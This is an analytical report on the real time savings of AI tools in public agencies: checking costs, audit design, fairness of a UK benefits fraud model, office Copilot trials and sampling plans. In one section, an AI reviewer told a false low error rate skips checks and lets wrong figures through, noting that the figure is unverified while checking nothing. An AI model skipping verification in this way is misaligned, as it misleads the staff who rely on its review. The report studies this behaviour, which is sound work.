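The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right office, which helps explain the low number. Applicants also rarely know that software rejected them. The department had reviewed 32 companies itself and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors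 reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, a gap that complaint counts could not have revealed.

### The UK model for benefit advances

People who apply for Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that look fraudulent. A caseworker reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

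DWP first published a detailed fairness analysis of the model in July 2025. Of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, it covered only age, because the department lacked data on the others, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Sex, race and disability were among the eight left out. The analysis also covered some other characteristics, including whether the claimant was a UK national. The auditors say the model refers too many older claimants and too many non-UK nationals.

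*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes passages showing that the model was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, and that caseworkers were less likely to find those flags justified. This is good evidence of a fault. The evidence is less clear for non-UK nationals. The model also flagged them more often, but caseworkers then rejected their requests at the same rate as those of UK nationals. The model may have been equally accurate for both groups, or caseworkers may have shared its bias, because accuracy was judged by their decisions and they may trust a flag more readily for some people than for others. Mixing randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones, without telling caseworkers which were which, would help to separate these explanations.

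The department compares the model with a random control group, which Michigan and Australia never did, and reports that the model is about three times as good at identifying fraud risk. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the people the model flags are honest, which also depends on how common fraud is. A tool three times as good as random selection is wrong about 97 of every 100 people it flags if 1% of all requests are fraudulent, and about 40 of every 100 if 20% are.

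DWP's top official has since told Parliament that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. The savings came from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers rejected, an average of at most about £700 each. The department credits its wider controls with preventing far more fraud, but when asked, it did not disclose what the model cost. It has published an official transparency record but withheld details in 17 fields, saying they could help fraudsters.

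DWP has promised to retrain the model and repeat the fairness analysis. In April 2026, an assessment of the model's effectiveness was still due later that year. Retraining may reduce the age and nationality gaps, but it won't provide any information on the other eight characteristics. DWP could ask a random sample of applicants for the missing details in a voluntary survey kept apart from their claims, so Amnesty International went a little too far when it told Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Some applicants would decline, probably including those most worried about the benefits office.

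## How much of the time saved is spent on checking

DWP told Parliament what its model for benefit advances had saved but not what it had cost. Similarly, public bodies that report how many minutes an AI drafting tool saves often leave out the time it adds, mainly the time staff spend checking the drafts and the time someone later spends dealing with errors the staff missed.

### What counts as a saving

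Lijo gives the example of two analysts who each use AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft, sends it on unchecked and finishes in six. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes on the brief but leaves someone else to deal with two wrong figures.

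A fair comparison has to include that later work:

net saving per task = unaided time − time to instruct the AI, wait, check and repair − (extra escaped errors per task × downstream cost of each)

The last term includes only the extra errors that come with using AI, because people make mistakes without it too. If a tool reduces errors, the term becomes a gain.

Suppose an official takes 40 minutes to write a letter without AI. With AI, the official spends 2 minutes on instructions, 1 minute waiting, 15 minutes checking and an average of 4 minutes on corrections. The total is 22 minutes, which saves 18. Checking and corrections take 19 minutes, about half of the 37 minutes that AI would otherwise save.

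Now suppose that three more letters in every hundred go out with an error. If each error takes 200 minutes to sort out, that adds an average of 6 minutes a letter (0.03 × 200), and the net saving falls from 18 minutes to 12. The *break-even point* is 600 minutes per error (18/0.03), so the tool saves time only if sorting out an error takes less than ten hours.

An agency can calculate this threshold before it knows how much staff time its errors take up, and then judge whether they fall above or below it. A misspelt name in an internal note takes minutes to fix, while a wrongly refused benefit can lead to weeks of letters and an appeal. The calculation covers only staff time unless the agency also quantifies the harm to the claimant.

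The threshold can be much lower than ten hours. Lijo calculates it for an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave management consultants a task that GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

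The number of extra errors comes from an audit, and auditors miss errors too. If they catch only a third of the errors in both kinds of letter, they will find one extra error per hundred letters instead of three. The break-even point would then appear to be 1,800 minutes per extra error instead of 600, and the tool would look safer than it is.

The time spent on the audit also reduces the saving, most of all in a small agency. If an agency sends 1,000 letters a month and spends 30 minutes on each of 200 checks, the audit takes 6 minutes per letter sent and cuts the net saving from 12 minutes to 6.

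### How long to check each draft

Lijo also proposes a model of how much checking is worthwhile. It uses four quantities:

- q, the share of AI drafts that contain an error
- κ (kappa), the average number of minutes a reviewer needs to find an error that is there
- R, the minutes it takes to repair an error found during checking
- c, the minutes an escaped error costs later

A reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before. The expected cost of checking a draft and dealing with its errors is

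V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + e^(−V/κ) × c]

Another minute of checking lowers this cost only while q × (c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ) is greater than 1. At the start, when V is 0, that requires an error rate above

q† = κ/(c − R)

Below q†, checking costs more time than it saves. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, q† is 5/590, which is the 0.85% threshold mentioned earlier. The formulas then give these results:

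| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking | Checking, repairs and escaped errors, per draft | Cost per draft with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 14.4 min | 30 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 9.5 min | 12 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

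Suppose the tool saves 20 minutes of drafting per letter, and staff made no errors before they used it. With a 10% error rate, checking, repairs and missed errors use up 18.3 of the 20 minutes, even if the reviewer spends the optimal amount of time checking. With a 2% error rate, they use up about half of the 20 minutes.

In this model, the share of drafts that still contain an error after checking is the same whether the tool gets 10% or 1% wrong. Reviewers check less as the tool improves, because checking finds fewer errors. A better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. The low-prevalence effect, in which people unintentionally miss errors that are rare, has a similar result, but the reviewers in this model sensibly choose to spend less time looking.

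Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If citations halved κ to 2.5 minutes, half as many errors would escape, and the cost per draft at a 10% error rate would fall from 18.3 to 11.4 minutes. Halving the tool's error rate instead would reduce the cost only to 14.4 minutes.

Checking also limits how much any AI can speed up the work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, reports that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an output. If people review every output, even an instant and flawless model can make the work only 3.7 times as fast (404/109). OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. Experts took the 109 minutes to grade outputs for the test, so an ordinary review might be quicker.

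### The cost of trusting a tool too much

A reviewer who overestimates the tool's reliability will stop checking too early. If the true error rate is m times what the reviewer believes, the loss from stopping early is κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided the reviewer still does some checking.

Suppose a tool gets 10% of drafts wrong but the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. The reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes and misses ten times as many errors. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses much less, about 7 minutes a draft, because the longer checks let fewer errors through.

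A correct overall error rate can also mislead reviewers. In the earlier example, the tool got about 2% of all referrals wrong, but it got half of the referrals with handwritten statements wrong. A caseworker who spent 4.3 minutes on every file, the time that suits a 2% error rate, would miss errors in about 21% of the handwritten files. With the same values for κ, R and c, the average loss per handwritten file would be 104 minutes greater than if the caseworker had checked for the time that suits a 50% error rate.

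### Where the model fails

The formulas depend on several assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding it rises with checking time along the curve above.
- Repairs don't introduce new errors.
- Reviewers know the tool's error rate and take the full later cost of an escaped error into account.
- Reviewers decide in advance how long to check, and don't stop at the first error.

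Lijo tested some of these assumptions by changing them. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the share of errors that escape is no longer constant, but it varies little, from 0.84% when the tool gets 2% of drafts wrong to 0.60% when it gets 30% wrong. With differently shaped detection curves, the formula for checking time fails, but reviewers who trusted the tool too much still never did better than those who knew its true error rate.

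The detection curve is doubtful for case summaries in particular, because it implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. A caseworker who reads only the summary will never find out that it left out a complaint on page 41 of the case file. Suppose the tool gets 10% of summaries wrong and a fifth of those errors are omissions of this kind. Then 2% of summaries would still contain an error however long the caseworker checked them, and the time lost per summary would rise from 18.3 minutes to about 29, turning a 20-minute saving into a loss of about 9 minutes.

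Reviewers may not count all the time lost to an escaped error either, because the claimant or another office often loses most of it. If an error wastes 600 minutes in total but the caseworker's own team loses only 60 of them, the caseworker's q† is 5/50, or 10%. Checking the drafts of a tool that gets 10% of them wrong would then not seem worthwhile, though counting all 600 minutes would justify spending more than 12 minutes on each draft.

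Some consequences of errors, such as harm to a child, can't sensibly be expressed in minutes, so the model is a poor guide to how much checking a barring referral needs. It is more useful for internal notes and routine letters, where errors mostly waste staff time.

### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The drafts were short briefs on three companies' quarterly results, and each contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes / 600 minutes).

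When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At a 2% error rate it skipped checking in about three reviews out of four, and at 10% and above it always checked every line.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, when 30% were. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate for the same drafts, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work.

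Warning the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing. An agency that uses an AI reviewer might do better to leave an unproven accuracy figure out of its instructions.

The reviewer missed the errors because it didn't look. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. People are less reliable, as the Greek teachers showed even with the right answers in front of them. The test also covered only one model, which had the relevant costs in its instructions and could do the arithmetic. The result is therefore good evidence that a false accuracy figure can make an AI reviewer careless, but weak evidence about how long caseworkers spend checking.

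### Why faster drafting can lengthen the queue

An average saving per case doesn't show how long people wait for an answer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat an office as a queue in which cases arrive at random and wait for a single team. A standard formula gives the average wait before the team starts on a case:

average wait = λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T]))

λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour, T is the time the team spends on a case, and E means the average. Because the formula squares T, one very long case adds more to the wait than several short ones that take the same total time. Every case behind the long one has to wait until the team finishes it.

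In their main example, a case takes about an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of cases contain an error that escapes and comes back, which takes the same team another 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The overall average is 51 minutes, a saving of 9 minutes a case. The effect on waiting times depends on how busy the office is:

| Share of the team's time that the work would fill by hand | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, with AI |
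|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 min | 20 min | 74 min | 71 min |
| 60% | 50 min | 60 min | 110 min | 111 min |
| 90% | 297 min | 187 min | 357 min | 238 min |

At 60% utilization, AI lengthens the average wait by ten minutes but shortens the work on each case, so the total time from arrival to completion barely changes and the harm in this example is slight. Above about 76%, AI shortens the wait, and many public offices with backlogs are probably that busy.

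The result depends heavily on how many errors escape checking. If 25% of cases came back instead of 15%, the average AI-assisted case would take 65 minutes, and the average wait in the busiest office would rise from about 3 hours to about 46 hours. Missed errors can therefore cause far more delay than the checking itself.

Bartolucci and Vivo also argue that even sensible reviewers will check less when they are busy, because each minute of checking delays every case in the queue. In one of their examples, a reviewer who can roughly estimate how likely a draft is to contain an error checks any draft with at least an 11% chance. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the reviewer checks only those with at least a 33% chance, so more risky drafts go through unchecked.

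The office in this example could also overestimate its saving. If another team or the claimant dealt with the errors that the checks missed, the office would record 30 minutes a case instead of 51, and would report a saving of 30 minutes when the real saving was 9.

### Checking 50,000 consultation responses

The best published figures on checking time come from Consult, the consultation tool. According to the UK government's press release, the AI took about 2 hours and cost £240 for the water review, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, about 11 times as long as the AI took.

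However, the experts can't have read all 50,000 or so responses in 22 hours, which would allow only 1.6 seconds for each. Incubator for AI found that the median time to check one response was 19 seconds in the DWP consultation, and *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives a median of 23 seconds for the Scottish consultation. At about 20 seconds each, the experts could check roughly 4,000 responses in 22 hours, or 8% of the total. Checking all 50,000 would take nearly 280 hours.

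The 22 hours also leaves out the time policy experts spent reading the long submissions themselves, which the press release does not give. The units differ too, because the DWP evaluation counts each answer to each question as a response, while the water review counts submissions, which could contain several answers. However, most of those submissions came through campaigns, and if many used the same wording, a reviewer could check one copy for all of them.

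Even 280 hours is probably too low, because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest reviews take. In the DWP consultation, the median review took 19 seconds, but 22% lasted a minute or more. If review times follow a log-normal distribution, as task times often do, these figures imply a mean of about 58 seconds. Some of the slow reviews probably included interruptions, since the tool measured the time from opening one response to opening the next. The true mean is therefore likely between 20 and 58 seconds.

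| Check | Reviews | Hours at 20 seconds | Hours at 58 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, sample after the consultation closed | 3,400 | 19 | 55 |
| DWP, all three rounds | 108,138 | 601 | 1,742 |
| Water review, every response once | 50,000 | 278 | 806 |

The figure for all three DWP rounds counts the 17,000 responses in the double review twice because two people checked each one. The double review was mostly a one-off test of whether to use the tool. The sample checked after closing is closer to a routine output audit, and it took only about 3% as long.

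According to the press release, analysing all government consultations by hand takes 75,000 days of work a year and costs £20 million, or about £267 a day. At that rate, and with a 7.4-hour working day, the 22 hours of checking cost about £800, and checking every response would have cost between £10,000 and £29,000. Longer answers would cost more to check. In the DWP consultation, answers that reviewers checked in under five seconds averaged 14 words, while those that took over a minute averaged 70.

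Neither the press release nor the evaluation gives the time needed to sort the same responses by hand, so the share of the saving spent on checking is unknown. If sorting by hand took two minutes a response, for example, the water review would have needed about 1,670 hours. The experts' 22 hours would be about 1% of that, and a full check would take between 17% and 48% of it.

### Time savings in office trials

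Several governments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, on ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, covers one trial and summarises a larger study across 12 departments. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, covers another, and *Evaluation findings* reports on a trial across the Australian government.

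| Trial | Reported saving | How it measured time | Did anyone audit the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK work and pensions department | 19 minutes a day | Survey of users and non-users | No |
| 12 UK departments | 26 minutes a day | Users' own estimates | No |
| UK business department | From 1.3 hours for drafting a document to a loss of 0.6 hours for scheduling | Users' diaries and 11 timed sessions | Only in the timed sessions |
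| Australian government | About an hour a day on a few tasks | Surveys and interviews | No |

The 19-minute figure depends on an adjustment for interest in AI. The Department for Work and Pensions asked 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users how long they spent each day on eight tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. People chose from time bands, and the analysts used the bottom of each band. Users spent 10 minutes less than non-users before adjustment, and 11 minutes less after adjustment for job, age, health and similar factors. The difference rose to 19 minutes only when the analysts also adjusted for interest in AI, because enthusiasts seemed to spend longer on these tasks anyway. But users reported their interest after they had used the tool, so their answers may partly reflect how much they liked it.

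The 19 minutes is also an average per task, not a daily total. The eight savings, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searches, add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. The survey supports the claim that users thought they worked faster, but not a precise estimate of the time they saved.

The evaluation also relied on users to judge accuracy. In the same survey, 85% rated Copilot's meeting summaries good or very good, but the evaluation did not compare them with what people had said in the meetings. Some staff said in interviews that verifying the output cancelled out the time they had saved.

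The study across 12 departments was much larger, with 20,000 staff, but had no comparison group. Its figure of 26 minutes saved a day is the basis for the government's claim that Copilot could save officials two weeks a year.

The Department for Business and Trade went further in accounting for wasted work. In diaries covering one week, 300 staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as a loss if staff didn't use the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

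| Task | Average saving before adjustment | Average saving after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Data analysis | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Generating images | 1.5 hours | −0.5 hours |

These adjustments removed most of the saving for some tasks but little of it for drafting. They did not account for errors that staff failed to notice. Staff reported spending less time on quality checks for 51% of emails and more for 30% of slide presentations. Less checking is a real saving only if staff still catch the errors, and the diaries can't show whether they did.

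The department also timed 11 people on set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42 and scored higher for accuracy (4 out of 5 against 2.5). They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18 but scored only 1.5 for accuracy, against 5 for people working without Copilot, a difference that timing alone would have missed. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. Each group had only two or three people, so these results are only indicative.

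The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. It had not made productivity a main aim and collected little data on it, so the result doesn't show that it stayed the same.

In Australia, staff reported saving the most time on summaries, first drafts and searches. *Evaluation findings* concludes that verifying and editing the output cancelled out some of the gain, but doesn't say how much. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to activities. 61% of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's output, so to audit it they would first need staff to label it.

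People are often poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 tools. Lijo notes that they misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points. In a later METR study, returning programmers worked faster with AI, though the way they were selected may have affected that result. The four office trials also tested older tools, so current ones may well save more time.

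To find out how much of the time saved remains, an agency could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff, time both halves and have someone mark a random sample of finished work without knowing who used the tool. The sample would need to be large, because even a small rise in errors can cancel the saving. An official who saves 26 minutes a day loses the entire gain if, every 11 or 12 working days, the tool adds one error that takes someone five hours to sort out.

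## Ways to make checking cheaper, and what each gives up

A public body can spend less time on checking if people read fewer outputs or software does some of the reading. Four common ways to do this are skipping outputs the AI tool rates as high-confidence, using a second AI as the checker, concentrating checks where an error would do the most harm, and checking less after a run of cases with no errors found. Each method misses a different kind of error.

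### Skipping outputs the tool is confident about

If a tool gives each statement a confidence score, a reviewer can check the least certain statements first and stop at a cut-off score. To choose the cut-off, the team first checks every statement in a batch and finds the score above which errors are rare enough.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested this on six kinds of document work from financial firms, such as extracting the terms of a fund and summarising long filings. Four models did each task in three versions. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its source passages, state its confidence and decline to answer if the document didn't support an answer. In the third, it then reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja set the cut-offs on half the cases, aiming to leave no more than 1% of answers wrong, and tried them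 on the other half.

| Version | Share a person has to review | Combinations of model and task that stayed within the 1% limit | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus self-verification | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain version needs full review because it gives the reviewer no basis for skipping anything. Self-verification took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and broke the error limit in four combinations. The second version broke it in three, so Ahuja overstates the contrast by concluding that only self-verification broke the limit. A better argument against self-verification is that even a reviewer who knew where the errors were would have had to read 47% of its output to stay within the limit, compared with 40% for the second version. The 44% figure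 is therefore probably low because reviewers skipped too much.

The 1% limit also applies to single answers, not whole documents. If 1% of statements are wrong and errors are independent, about 18% of summaries with 20 statements contain at least one error.

The confidence scores were least useful when the models summarised real filings, the task closest to a case summary. A correct statement scored higher than a wrong one only about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 7% of the cited passages did not appear in the filing. Software can catch a fake quotation by searching the filing for it, but neither confidence scores nor citations can be used to detect an omission.

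Confidence scores worked better in a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). An AI rated 1,918 AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate, up to 50 times each, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence score. When people rated the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence instead, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when these reviewers also saw search results and evidence. Reviewers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, so an agency should use the scores to choose what people read but not display them.

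Just over half of the AI's mistakes were still in the sentences that nobody reviewed, which were the ones it was more confident about. The figures imply that it got about 236 sentences wrong, including about 125 of the 1,638 that nobody reviewed.

A follow-up across a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, because the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. The reviewers were online participants who did much worse than the AI on most of the tasks, so caseworkers who know their field might add more.

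An agency can test whether the scores work on its own files by auditing a random sample of the outputs that staff skip. If a sample of about 300 contains no errors, the agency can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of the skipped outputs are wrong. It should repeat the test when the model changes.

### A second AI as the checker

Having a second model read every output usually costs far less than having a person do it, but some methods call the model many times. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that, on coding tasks, one check could cost up to 53 times as much as the original output. Consult cost £240 for the water review, so one extra pass at the same price would hardly matter. A check at 53 times that price would cost about £12,800, which is within the estimated range for having people check every response. The paper also found that extra checks sometimes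 lowered accuracy.

The greater danger is that both models make the same mistake. If the first model gets a share p₁ of cases wrong and the second would get a share p₂ wrong, the share that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula for two models that judge the same statements. Suppose the model that writes the Barring Service's 1,200 monthly summaries gets 10% wrong, and the checker would get 5% wrong:

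| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Faulty summaries that pass, per month | Share of the writer's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 6 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 26 | 79% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | 60 | 50% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open models. Of the statements that two models both accepted, typically 8 to 37% were false on three of the study's datasets, and under 3% were false on a set of simple facts. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so a checker that reasons through the file should do better. But a checker that reads the first model's finished answer may share more of its errors.

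Choosing a checker from a different company helps only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues estimated models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of reading the activity showed no fall. A more accurate checker would usually be a better choice than one from a different company.

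Accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When a model marked a weaker model's answers, it overestimated the weaker model's accuracy. An audit run entirely by AI could therefore underestimate the error rate.

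Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, though, so some of the models' errors are matters of opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting, where three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. A second person is therefore likely to add more than a second AI, but at a much higher cost.

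Disagreements between models can show reviewers which answers to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A lawyer who correctly settled every question on which the models disagreed would have left at most 1.6% wrong, but might have had to read many questions.

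*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the cases every model gets wrong matter most, because no vote among the models can get them right. All 67 models in the study failed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. This was only 17 problems, and current models would probably solve some of them. A faulty answer key could also produce this pattern. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja found that one answer in an answer key was wrong, and that a model had looked perfect because it made the same mistake.

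The writer and the checker are particularly likely to share errors of omission. If both work from the same retrieved passages, both will miss any complaint those passages leave out. The checker should therefore search the whole file for complaints before it sees the summary. An agency can also test for contradictions by asking each model whether the file contains an earlier complaint and, separately, whether it contains none. If a model answers yes to both, staff know that one answer is wrong without reading the file. The test doesn't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

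A second AI can also reduce the amount of human review an output audit needs. The AI marks every output, people mark a random sample, and the team uses the difference between the two sets of marks on that sample to correct the AI's estimate of the error rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this reduces the number of human reviews needed even when the AI agrees only modestly with people. In the standard version of this correction, if the AI's marks explain 30% of the variation in the human marks, people would need to review about 140 outputs instead of 200 for the same precision. The method estimates how common errors are, but it doesn't find the errors in outputs that people haven't read.

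### More checking where an error would do more harm

With risk tiers, an agency checks more where an error could do more harm. State of Oregon guidance sets the tiers by type of use. An agency can also sort individual cases, for example by reading every letter that refuses a benefit but only a sample of those that confirm an appointment. Checking is worth the time at a lower error rate when an uncaught error would do more harm, so both levels of review can be justified for the same tool.

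Ro and colleagues used an experiment to set priorities for checking AI work done in several steps. They inserted faults at each step, such as a changed instruction or a wrong output, and measured how much worse the final answer became. Across more than 100 workflows, faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them, and faults in the first step did the second most. An agency could use the same method on a tool that reads scanned pages, extracts dates and then writes a summary. Officials would still have to decide which wrong answers would hurt someone, because the experiment only measures how faults affect the answer.

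The weak point of any tier system is a serious case in the low tier. Suppose 120 of the Barring Service's 1,200 monthly referrals are especially serious. Staff are meant to read all of these files and 5% of the rest, but the sorting puts 12 of the serious ones in the low tier. If 5% of summaries are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they could find, the results over a year are:

| Serious referrals | Cases a year | Faulty summaries | Errors that escape |
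|---|---|---|---|
| In the high tier | 1,296 | 65 | 13 |
| In the low tier by mistake | 144 | 7 | 7 |

The misplaced cases are a tenth of the serious referrals but account for about a third of the undetected errors in those referrals. The real share could be much higher, because this calculation assumes that misplaced cases have the same error rate as the others. If the AI summary determines the tier, it may leave out the complaint that made the case serious, and the same omission then removes the check that could have caught it. It would be safer to assign tiers from information that doesn't depend on the summary, such as the type of allegation on the employer's form.

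A random sample of the low tier can reveal misplaced cases, but slowly. In this example, about 1.1% of low-tier cases are misplaced, so a monthly sample of 55 would include at least one misplaced case in slightly under half of months. The reviewer would have to check whether each case belongs in that tier as well as whether its summary is accurate.

Putting a harmless case in the high tier only wastes time, so it makes sense to choose the higher tier when in doubt. But managers have a reason to choose the lower tier, because it means less work.

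### Checking less after a run of clean cases

In 1943 Harold Dodge, of the Bell Telephone system, published a plan for inspecting goods on a production line. It adjusts the amount of checking automatically. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the rules, which would work like this for AI output:

1. Check every output until *i* in a row are correct.
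2. Then check only a fraction *f*, chosen at random.
3. At the first error, go back to checking everything.

Reviewers correct each error they find. If the tool gets a share *p* of outputs wrong, the average share checked in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance that *i* outputs in a row are correct. When errors are rare, this chance is high and the plan spends most of its time on sampling. The share of outputs that are still wrong after checking is p × (1 − F). With i = 100 and f = 5%, the results are:

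| Tool's error rate | Share of outputs checked | Outputs still wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 3% | 53% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The final error rate peaks at about 1.5%, when the tool gets around 2.5% of outputs wrong. Worse tools trigger so much full checking that fewer errors remain. The plan's main attraction is that the agency doesn't need to know the tool's error rate in advance.

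The plan needs staff who can switch between tasks at short notice. At a 3% error rate, it alternates between full checking and sampling, with each phase lasting about 670 outputs on average, or about 17 days at the Barring Service's volume. Hryniewicz calls the return to full checking after a single error the plan's weakest point. In a 1951 variant by Dodge and Torrey, inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second error soon after the first, so they switch less often but respond more slowly when quality falls.

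The averages also hold only over many items. Mayureesawan (2014), in *A Study of the Effect of Length of Production Line*, simulated smaller versions of the plan and found that the formula was reliable in every case only when there were about 2,000 items or more. An agency that sends 600 letters a year would check the first 100 and then at least about 25 of the rest, or 21% of the total, even if the tool made no mistakes.

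### Why errors must be independent and reviewers must catch them

Dodge's formula assumes that every output has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of whether the others were wrong. A run of 100 correct outputs is good evidence about the next 100 only if that assumption holds. With AI tools it can fail when a vendor updates the model or a rule changes, because many errors may then appear together while staff are checking only 5% of outputs. At that rate, an average of 19 errors would get through before a reviewer found the first one.

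Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the final error rate without this assumption. The limit becomes (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), which for this plan is 19/120, or 15.8%, instead of 1.5%. Statisticians describe this worst case as the work of an "evil demon" who knows when inspectors are checking everything and places errors only at other times. An AI tool's errors need not follow this pattern, but an agency should return to full checking whenever it learns of a change to the model or the rules, without waiting to find an error.

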